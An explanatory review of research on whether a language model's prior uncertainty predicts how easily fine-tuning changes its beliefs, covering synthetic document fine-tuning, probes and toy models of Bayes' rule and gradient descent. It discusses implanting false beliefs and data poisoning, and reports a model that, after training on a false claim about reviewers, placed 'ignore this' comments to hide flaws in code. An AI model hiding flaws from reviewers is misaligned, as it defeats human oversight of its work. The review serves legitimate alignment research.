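# Does a language model's prior uncertainty predict how easily fine-tuning changes its beliefs?

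## What does it mean for a model to hold a fact weakly?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and picks up facts along the way, so most models answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Further training can replace such an answer with a false one. It seems natural to guess that training changes weakly held facts more easily than firmly held ones. This is hard to test, partly because "weakly" and "easily" each have several meanings, and the measurements behind them often disagree.

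The answer matters to people who change or protect models. Developers who update models with recent documents want to add new facts without damaging old ones. Attackers who put false material in training data (known as poisoning) want to know which facts are easiest to change. Some safety researchers also plant falsehoods. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught a model wrong instructions for dangerous tasks, so that a person who got past its safeguards would receive a useless recipe. For this to work, the model has to keep the planted belief when it is challenged.

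Here, "belief" means a model's measurable preference for one answer over the alternatives, across many ways of asking. It implies nothing about consciousness. Wang and colleagues use a similar working definition, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts.

### How training changes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", most of the probability might fall on the token that begins "Canberra" and some on "Sydney". The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

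Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these scores, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of texts, often questions with example answers. Continual pre-training continues it on ordinary text, such as a year of news. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method of Wang and colleagues, another model generates thousands of documents written as if a chosen claim were true, and the target model trains on them in the same way as on ordinary text.

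Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The researcher freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. When Wang and colleagues implanted blatantly false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, full fine-tuning produced stronger belief than LoRA did. A fact that survives LoRA training may therefore not survive full fine-tuning.

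### Measuring the prior

A model's prior is the probability it gives an answer before the fine-tuning under study. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10. The simplest measure of its prior is the probability of the true answer, 0.60.

Log-odds compare the true answer with one named rival:

log-odds = ln( p(true) / p(rival) )

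The log-odds of the correct answer are ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 against Sydney and ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79 against Melbourne. Equal probabilities would give zero. Log-odds are well suited to studying overwriting because fine-tuning usually has to make one particular false answer more probable than the correct one.

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

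For the three cities, the terms are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33, which add up to 1.30 bits (the terms shown are rounded). Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and its maximum for three answers is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

A second example is the birth year of a minor painter. The model again gives the true answer a probability of 0.60, but it spreads the rest over forty wrong years at 0.01 each.

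| Measure | Capital of Australia | Painter's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds against the strongest rival | 0.69 | 4.09 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 3.10 bits |
| Chance that two sampled answers agree | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The birth year is the weaker fact when measured by entropy but much stronger when measured by log-odds, because no single wrong year is nearly as probable as the right one. If two researchers both expected fine-tuning to change weakly held facts first, but one ranked facts by entropy and the other by log-odds, they would make opposite predictions about the same model.

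Comparing answers in pairs also has a built-in bias, which *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes. Suppose half the statements in the training texts are correct and the other half are divided evenly among N different errors. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. If N is at least two, the truth is more probable than the error in every pairwise comparison, even though the errors together have half the probability.

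Free-form answers need another approach, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Researchers sample several answers to the same question and check how far they agree. To calculate semantic entropy, they group the answers by meaning and apply the entropy formula to the groups. With five samples, semantic entropy ranges from zero when all five agree to 2.32 bits when all five differ, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains. A three-to-two split gives 0.97 bits. Researchers studying fine-tuning and hallucination sort facts in roughly this way, by how reliably the model gets them right.

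One can also ask the model how sure it is. Without special training, the reply is almost useless as a guide to accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy. After fine-tuning the correlation was 0.73, but the trained models' confidence was read from their internal activity by a classifier, not stated in words. When stated confidence does track other measures, it may track only one of them. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it tracks token probability more closely than entropy.

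Token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and varied only the prompt before each answer. With the models' parameters unchanged, the mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. An experimenter who used different prompts before and after fine-tuning could therefore record a large change that training did not cause.

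A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its output. Researchers record that activity while the model processes statements already known to be true or false, then fit a simple classifier to tell them apart. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false statements. They concede that a probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

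None of these measures captures how much evidence a belief rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. An ideal observer who starts with no view and sees one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who sees twenty heads in forty. One more head moves the first prediction to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. A belief's resilience is the amount of contrary evidence needed to move it. The paper measured something close to resilience in nine open models by supplying evidence in the prompt and then adding new tosses. Sixty-four earlier observations should weigh as much as 64 new ones. They weighed as much as 20 to 53 when the model had read the tosses one by one, and 9 to 151 when it had read only the totals. The models formed these beliefs from a prompt, and facts stored in the parameters may behave differently.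 Still, there is little reason to assume that a probability of 0.60 determines how quickly fine-tuning will overturn a stored fact.

### Different reasons for a low probability

People use the word "uncertainty" for at least three conditions, and a single score can look the same in all of them.

A model may hold a fact weakly because it has seen too little text on the subject. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimates how often facts occurred in the training data of OLMo, an open model, and compares these frequencies with the model's chance of recalling the facts correctly. That chance rose steadily with the logarithm of frequency, and the relationship appeared early in training.

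A model may also hold a fact weakly because it saw many contradictory texts about it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such contradictions by inventing 2,000 people and giving half of them two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university a person attended. They continued the pre-training of four models on these texts, and trained matching models on a version without the conflicts. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, they examined the prediction forming at successive layers. Its entropy fell similarly in both versions until layer 40. After that, it kept falling toward zero in the model trained without conflicts, but rose toward one in the other as probability moved onto the competing answer.

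More text of the same kind would help with the first condition but not the second. The usual technical terms only partly match this distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that further data can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that it can't, such as the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Uncertainty from conflicting sources falls somewhere between the two, since one authoritative document might resolve it.

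A false claim's plausibility is how likely the model finds it before any training on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the false claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A model could know a fair amount about Roman concrete and still find this reasonably likely. Another of the paper's false claims, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradicts a great deal of physics in the training data. A model can even favour the false version from the start when the claim is about news from after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues found this with surprising real events, which the model considered less likely than the invented versions.

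Entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers, such as "name an animal that lives in the desert", even if the model isn't ignorant of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a necessary detail missing. Every score became worse at picking out wrong answers when several right ones were possible. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect, semantic entropy dropped from 0.589 to 0.429 and stated confidence from 0.611 to 0.262. An experiment that uses such a score to select "uncertain" facts may well include facts that the model holds firmly.

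### What "easy to overwrite" can mean

How easily a belief changes needs to be defined as carefully as the prior. Researchers can count how much training, in documents or in passes over them, it takes for the new claim to overtake the old answer. They can also fix the amount of training and report either the final level, meaning how strongly the model favours the new claim at the end, or the shift, which is the final level minus the prior.

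Which of two facts counts as easier to implant can depend on whether one measures the final level of belief or the size of the shift. Suppose two false claims receive identical training, and the first rises from a probability of 0.30 to 0.90 while the second rises from 0.01 to 0.80. The first has the higher final level, but the second has the larger shift, 0.79 against 0.60. The second claim's log-odds against all other answers together also rise twice as much, by 6.0 against 3.0. A claim that seems resistant may only have needed more training, since Wang and colleagues found that belief kept growing with more documents and more passes.

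Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues break it down into whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether it resembles true statements in the model's internal activity. A claim can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. For example, a model implanted with a false cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked the model to criticise a text that stated it.

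The last outcome is spread, the change in answers to questions on which nobody trained the model. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post, examines whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet also raises its credence that astronomy textbooks will need updating, which would be a reasonable inference. Priming is spread that doesn't follow logically from the new fact, as when a newly learned word turns up in unrelated answers. A fact could be hard to overwrite and cause wide spread once overwritten, or be easy to overwrite and cause little, so a result about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for the others.

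### When a high score is not belief

Wang and colleagues used four tests of whether a model believed an implanted false claim. The first was a multiple-choice question with the implanted claim among four options, which might not include the truth. The second was a multiple-choice question that included both the true and the false claim. In the third, the model answered open questions and a second model graded the answers. In the fourth and most demanding test, the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and reasoned about which was right. For comparison, instead of fine-tuning the model, they put the false description in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Prompting was at least as good as fine-tuning at getting the model to accept plausible claims, but much worse for the most implausible ones.

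A critique on an online forum argued that this comparison is evidence against the tests. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so if a prompted model passes, the result is a false positive. The critic then told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four tests, and stayed at or near 100% when the critic added instructions that pushed it toward the truth.

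Plain questions, with no instruction to pretend, may still measure belief well enough, and the critic accepts this for models in ordinary use. But if researchers use the scores to improve their methods of implanting beliefs, a method that subtly cues the model to pretend will look like a success. The critic tried to fix this by using claims that would hurt someone if the model acted on them, hoping that safety training would block the pretence, but the results were inconclusive. With the claim that bleach makes a good sports drink, the fine-tuned model scored low and the model told to pretend scored highest, at about 20%.

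Challenging the model distinguishes prompted claims from trained ones somewhat better. When Slocum and colleagues placed false claims in persuasive prompts, the claims passed standard truth probes, but the models often dropped them when told to reason from first principles or during a four-turn argument with another model. Claims implanted by SDF mostly held up, except for the most egregious ones. The persuasive prompts tried to convince the model and did not order it to pretend, which may explain why their claims often failed under pressure similar to what the honey prompt withstood.

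Studies also disagree about how much prompting changes probe results. Sturgeon and colleagues had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the characters in every identity test, yet the probe's scores for the characters' outdated beliefs barely changed. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The kind of prompt probably explains the conflict with Slocum and colleagues, who gave the model a page of supporting detail for one claim rather than an instruction to be Darwin.

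Training on documents doesn't rule out role-play either. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on documents stating that a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted on the claim to a moderate degree when doing so was harmless, and much less when doing so would have harmed the user. Because the documents labelled the claim false, at least part of the change was probably in the model's prediction of how Qwen3 answers.

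## Why might weakly held facts give way first?

The idea that fine-tuning changes weakly held facts first comes mainly from three sources, each of which gives it some support: experiments in which the prompt contradicts the model, Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, and the mathematics of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. But which beliefs count as weak depends on the source, and the mathematics of gradient descent also implies that a firm belief can end up moving further than a weak one.

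### Contradicting a model in its prompt

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, hypothesised that a model relies more on prior knowledge when a question concerns a person, place or thing that appeared often in its training data. Suppose a prompt states that Harry Potter hugged Lord Voldemort and then asks how friendly they are. The training data contains a great deal about their enmity, which should outweigh the hug. If the prompt is instead about two unknown people called Susie and Alia, the model has no information about their relationship other than the hug.

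To test this they defined two scores. The persuasion score measures how far one context, a sentence placed before the question, moves the model's answers:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) )

Here c is the context, q is the question, and the sum runs over the possible answers a. The baseline p(a | q) is the model's distribution of answers averaged over contexts. If the baseline is the earlier probabilities of 0.60 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne, and a sentence naming Sydney changes them to 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the score is 0.61. The score is zero when the context leaves the probabilities unchanged.

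A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from the YAGO database of facts. For each relation they chose 50 real entities, had GPT-4 invent 50 more, and wrote 600 contexts, some plain statements, some emphatic and some negated. They then asked six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, open and yes-or-no questions. Pythia's training data are public, so they could also count how often each entity appeared near its answer there.

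In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no difference, and the gap generally widened with model size. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Very familiar entities tended to have low susceptibility, while unfamiliar ones ranged from low to high.

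The result is only indirect evidence that weakly held facts give way first, because the score counts movement in any direction, including toward the right answer. In the example above, a sentence that raised Canberra to 0.98 and left 0.01 for each rival would score 0.42, although it only confirms the right answer. A model that starts out unsure has more room for such movement. Only six of the 600 contexts mentioned any given entity, so an entity's susceptibility is mostly an average over sentences about something else.

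In newer models, the effect of a subject's fame seems to depend on whether the model has already answered when it sees a contradiction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five such models 450 factual questions, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. When the sentence simply preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, and fame made little difference in four of the five models. Fame mattered when the model gave its own answer before seeing the false sentence. Llama 4 Maverick then followed the sentence in 85% of cases about obscure subjects and 54% of cases about famous ones. Across the five models, each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale of Wikipedia page views cut the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40%.

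Results about prompts may not carry over to fine-tuning, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model can draw on both the document and its stored knowledge, and an instruction can influence which one it uses. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the document fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changes the stored knowledge, and the experimenter can repeat the false text many times, so a sentence that has no effect in a prompt might still change the model's answer after a thousand repetitions in training.

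Familiarity may also matter for facts stored in a model's parameters. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examines which of the facts that researchers had written into models survive later fine-tuning. The surviving edits typically involved common words such as "English" and "piano", while the erased ones tended to involve rare terms such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens. This evidence comes from reading examples by hand, so it suggests a pattern but doesn't measure its size.

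### What Bayes' rule predicts

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner revises a belief, and it is simplest in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln( p(evidence | claim true) / p(evidence | claim false) )

Suppose each new document is 2.7 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so that it adds 1 to the log-odds. A reasoner who gave the claim a probability of 0.4 needs one document to think it more likely true than false. One who gave it 0.05 needs three, and one who gave it 0.001 needs seven. Under this version of the rule, less probable claims need more documents. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same equation to examples in a prompt, but modifies it so that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones.

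The calculation assumes that every document carries the same evidential weight for every reasoner. That assumption fails when the reasoner is estimating a rate, such as the share of reliable sources that give a certain answer. Statisticians describe beliefs about a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The probability that the next source gives the answer is a/(a + b), and each new source adds one to a if it gives that answer or one to b if it doesn't.

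Beta(1, 1) is the belief of someone who has seen no observations, and Beta(1000, 1000) is the belief of someone who has seen about a thousand on each side. Both give a probability of 0.5, and both have the maximum entropy for two answers. Ten observations that all favour the same answer would move the first belief to 11/12, or 0.917, but the second only to 1010/2010, or 0.502. The second belief would need ten thousand such observations to reach 0.917.

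As in the coin example, probability alone doesn't show how resilient a belief is, and a confident belief can be the more fragile one. Someone who has seen 18 observations for the true answer and none for the false one has a Beta(1, 19) belief, which gives the false answer a probability of 0.05. Ten observations for the false answer raise that to 0.37. The same ten would move a Beta(1000, 1000) belief much less.

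For language models, this suggests that ignorance and well-documented disagreement should behave differently even when they produce the same score. Models that Pham and colleagues trained on conflicting biographies gave each of the two competing details an average probability between 0.34 and 0.43, while models trained without conflicts gave the detail 0.60 to 0.66. By that measure, the conflicting facts look weakly held. Yet the models trained on conflicts had learned both versions well, and each version was among the two most probable continuations in 74 to 89% of trials.

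An ideal reasoner that kept count of its evidence would change its mind less easily about weakly held facts than about facts it had never encountered. Models probably don't keep such a count. Li and colleagues conclude from their coin experiments that models don't track the amount of evidence in a prompt, but estimate its weight afresh each time from the prompt's text. A model has no such text to use when the fact is stored in its parameters.

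Li and colleagues installed beliefs by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activity so that it gives a chosen answer. After sixteen new coin tosses, at most 12% of the installed belief survived in one eight-billion-parameter model and 24% in another, compared with 42% and 43% for beliefs formed from a written record of tosses. A 27-billion-parameter model with a different design kept both kinds of belief about equally well. They did not test beliefs installed by fine-tuning, and steering was the closest they came.

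A model's parameters may hold something like an evidence count for large bodies of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a compressor of its training data and derives a theorem that further training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. On this account, further training easily undoes the effects of a small fine-tuning set but not those of the pre-training data. The theorem concerns whole datasets, though, so applying it to a single fact with a few hundred mentions would be a stretch.

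### What gradient descent predicts

Models learn by gradient descent, not by applying Bayes' rule. Each step changes the parameters slightly, in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the training text. A simple case shows what this implies for firm and weak beliefs.

Suppose a model chooses between one true answer and one false one. Let p be the probability of the false answer and z its log-odds against the true one:

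z = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Training on text that contains the false answer reduces the loss, −ln p. When z rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the loss falls at the rate 1 − p. If gradient descent acts directly on z, and the unit of time absorbs the size of the steps, then

dz/dt = 1 − p

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, interprets this gap between the target and the model's prediction as the force that a training example exerts. The force is greatest when the model is most wrong and fades as it learns. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts the change in log-odds into a change in probability:

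dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

This speed is greatest at p = 1/3. Below that point, the log-odds may change quickly while the probability hardly changes, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is large in log-odds but tiny in probability. Above p = 1/3, the shrinking force slows both.

Since 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^z), one can solve the equation for the time needed to get from a starting value z₀ to a later value z₁:

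t = (z₁ − z₀) + (e^z₁ − e^z₀)

For example, going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.9 raises the log-odds by 5.14 and the plain odds, e^z, by 8.95, for a total of 14.1 units of time. The table gives results for three starting points.

| Starting probability of the false answer | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 | After 5 units | After 10 units | After 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
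| 0.05 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The firmest belief, in the top row, takes longest to flip, but how much longer depends on the threshold. It needs nearly eleven times as much training as the weakest belief to reach 0.5, but less than twice as much to reach 0.9, because going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 10.2 units regardless of the starting point.

The false answers' final probabilities always keep their original order, but the sizes of their shifts may not. After 5 units, the belief whose false answer started at 0.05 has shifted most, by 0.57, while the firmest belief has shifted by only 0.11. After 20 units, the firmest has shifted most, by 0.91, compared with 0.55 for the weakest. Confident beliefs take longer to overturn but eventually shift more because they have further to go. Two experimenters who stopped training at different points could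 therefore reach opposite conclusions about which beliefs shift most, even if their models had learned in the same way.

Confidence also protects a belief less under gradient descent than it would in a reasoner who counts evidence. Each tenfold drop in the false answer's starting probability adds only about 2.3 units to the training needed to reach even odds. A reasoner who started with no view would give the false answer a probability of 0.05 after 18 observations of the true answer and 0.001 after 998. Returning to even odds would then take 18 contrary observations in the first case and 998 in the second, about 55 times as many. Gradient descent would take 3.9 units of training from 0.05 and 7.9 from 0.001, about twice as many.

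The equations depend only on p, so they predict the same path for a model trained on no documents about a claim as for one trained on a thousand documents on each side. If real models respond differently to fine-tuning in these two cases, the cause must be something this toy model omits.

### What the two-answer model leaves out

The toy model's most important omission is that facts share parameters. It assumes training can change the log-odds of one fact without affecting any other. In a real network, a training step that makes one answer more probable changes parameters that many other answers also depend on.

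Ren makes this precise by splitting the effect of a single training step into three factors:

change in log-probabilities on example 2 after training on example 1 ≈ −(step size) × A × K × G

G is the gap between prediction and target on example 1, the force described above. K measures how far the two examples depend on the same parameters. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities on example 2 still add up to one. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one training step on a "4" also made a "9" more likely to be classified as a 4, but hardly affected the predictions for a "0", which looks less like a 4.

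The toy model in effect assumes that K is the same for every fact and zero between facts, and both assumptions are doubtful. If some facts are more firmly embedded than others with the same probability, the same force would move them by different amounts, and K could reflect that difference. Ren's formula is also an approximation for small steps, and the terms it drops can matter over long training.

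Language models forget more when new facts overlap with ones they already know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, along with similar facts. The models then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million of them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that forgetting can also happen before a model learns much. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new individuals, a model lost much of what it knew about the old ones while learning very little about the new.

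A stored fact might therefore weaken because the model is training on something else, and how long it survives depends on the rest of the training set as well as its prior. Sharing can also help a fact survive. For example, the physics that contradicts the false cube law of gravity could keep pulling the model back toward the truth in ways that the claim's starting probability doesn't capture.

Answers with several tokens are also difficult to analyze. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the same three-factor formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, analyzes only the first token of the response because whole sequences are too complex. This works tolerably for Canberra and Sydney, which differ from the start, but badly for the birth years 1871 and 1874, which may share a first token and differ only later.

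Real questions also have more than two possible answers, so making one false answer more likely lowers the probability of other false answers as well as the true one. In synthetic document fine-tuning, much of the training also goes into predicting the details around the claim.

### Does fine-tuning follow Bayes' rule?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer to this question. They generated a 204-million-token corpus from about 100,000 facts and made some facts depend on others, so that where a person was educated affected their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on the corpus from scratch. They also ran an ideal reasoner that counted every sentence, as in the Beta example but with many possible answers.

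Then they changed facts in both. For the ideal reasoner, they had to specify how much evidence a change represented, and they used either 1,000 new observations or just enough to raise the new fact's probability to 0.95. In ordinary fine-tuning, the experimenter chooses a number of steps without specifying how much evidence those steps represent.

After fine-tuning with a very small adapter, the language model gave the new answer on the changed facts essentially every time. But when a change should also have altered a second answer, such as the person's most likely occupation, the model got that second answer right in only 1% of cases, so it looked like a good Bayesian only when tested on the trained facts.

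Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect a model to revise its beliefs sensibly when new information arrives, because neither pre-training nor later fine-tuning rewards it for doing so. They do mention some contrary evidence that fine-tuned models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. They also accept that a larger model might do better than theirs.

A more recent experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to reason in a more Bayesian way. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user over five rounds and learn after each round which flight the user preferred. One version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes.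 It agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the user's true choices. The original model did little better than chance. The fine-tuned models became better at using evidence in a prompt, but the experiment did not test whether training overwrites their stored facts in proportion to the evidence for them.

Li and colleagues propose a more direct comparison. Researchers would fine-tune one model on examples that look like evidence and another directly on the target probability until both give the same prediction, then show both the same contrary evidence. If the models revise their predictions at different rates, fine-tuning has stored something about the strength of the evidence that can't be read from the probability alone.

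## Are plausible falsehoods easier to implant?

Fine-tuning seems to implant plausible falsehoods more deeply than implausible ones. The main evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which researchers have used to teach large models about thirty false claims, from misreported news to impossible physics. One study found that a model's prior predicts fairly well which claims it will adopt. But the prior here was the probability the model gave the false claim, which is different from its uncertainty about the subject.

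### Turning one false claim into 40,000 documents

Wang and colleagues presented SDF in April 2025. It starts from what they call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. In one that Slocum and colleagues used, financial traders unconsciously set their prices at levels related to the Fibonacci sequence. The description names an invented economist who discovered this in 2018, cites an analysis of 14 million trades, and mentions a hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate as a result.

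The detail helps keep the documents consistent. A bare claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance does not specify whether the Earth's year would change, so different documents could contradict one another on this point.

A language model then condenses the description into a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans and writes particular documents of each kind. Finally, it criticises and rewrites each draft. Wang and colleagues at first reported that rewriting greatly strengthened the implanted belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had not seen the universe context, and some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

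To test which qualities of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and asked Claude to improve one feature at a time. Belief became much stronger when the documents agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

Their standard training set had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, which cost about $80 per claim to generate. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter on the mixture. Each synthetic document opened with a short tag, which was in the model's input but which the model was not trained to produce. As a result, the model learned to write about the claim mainly after the tag.

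A model trained without the web pages and the tag tends to bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. One model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

### Early signs that plausibility matters

Wang and colleagues tried twelve false claims, four in each of three classes. The first class was false news from after the cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends. One such claim was that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real project was the $500 billion Stargate). The second was false news from before the cutoff, such as that twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The third was blatant falsehoods, such as that the results of arithmetic depend on location.

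The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and repeated the tests on several other models. On the strictest of the four tests, which compared full descriptions, scores fell with each less plausible class of claims.

The artificial style of the documents probably doesn't limit the method. When Wang and colleagues taught models true news from after their training cutoff, synthetic documents worked about as well as the same number of tokens of real reporting.

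A claim that fails the strictest test can still influence what a model does. One of the claims was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. After training on this claim, a model told to hide flaws in its code sometimes put such comments before the flaws, even though it almost never judged the claim true when it compared the two versions of the claim. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so this behaviour is weak evidence of belief.

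### Twenty-four claims in four classes

Slocum and colleagues doubled the number of claims and added a class of subtle technical falsehoods. They sorted the claims into classes using rules of thumb about how hard each would be to implant.

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
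| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Specialist knowledge |
| Blatant | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island with 650,000 residents | Basic knowledge |

They implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes one layer of the network so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. An edit might change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit accepts only short statements linking a subject to an answer, so they had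 to split each universe context into many edits.

#### Does the model use the claim?

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that the claim could affect but that didn't state it. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to answer a question about safety procedures in commercial bakeries, which hotter ovens would affect. A third was to roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false version of the claim or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous responses from the scores.

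SDF and prompting did well on these tests, although neither did as well with blatantly false claims in practical tasks such as the oven code. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one part of a claim without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help.

Much of SDF's success here comes from the variety of its documents. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead worked about as well for direct questions, but much worse for questions about indirect consequences. The beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

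#### Does the claim survive a challenge?

The challenges were an instruction to reason from first principles, a text to criticise, and a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim.

The Kansas claim shows how SDF and prompting differ. Each model had to find the error in a passage saying that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% of voters had rejected it. The prompted model gave the real result. The SDF model quibbled about the details of an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. In the debate, the SDF model's opponent mostly argued that a win that narrow could not have had such immediate effects, and the SDF model defended the story with invented details about rural turnout.

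Blatant claims were the most fragile under challenge. When the researchers added a persuasive system prompt to an SDF model, the prompt also significantly weakened belief in these claims, though it slightly strengthened belief in the subtle and pre-cutoff ones.

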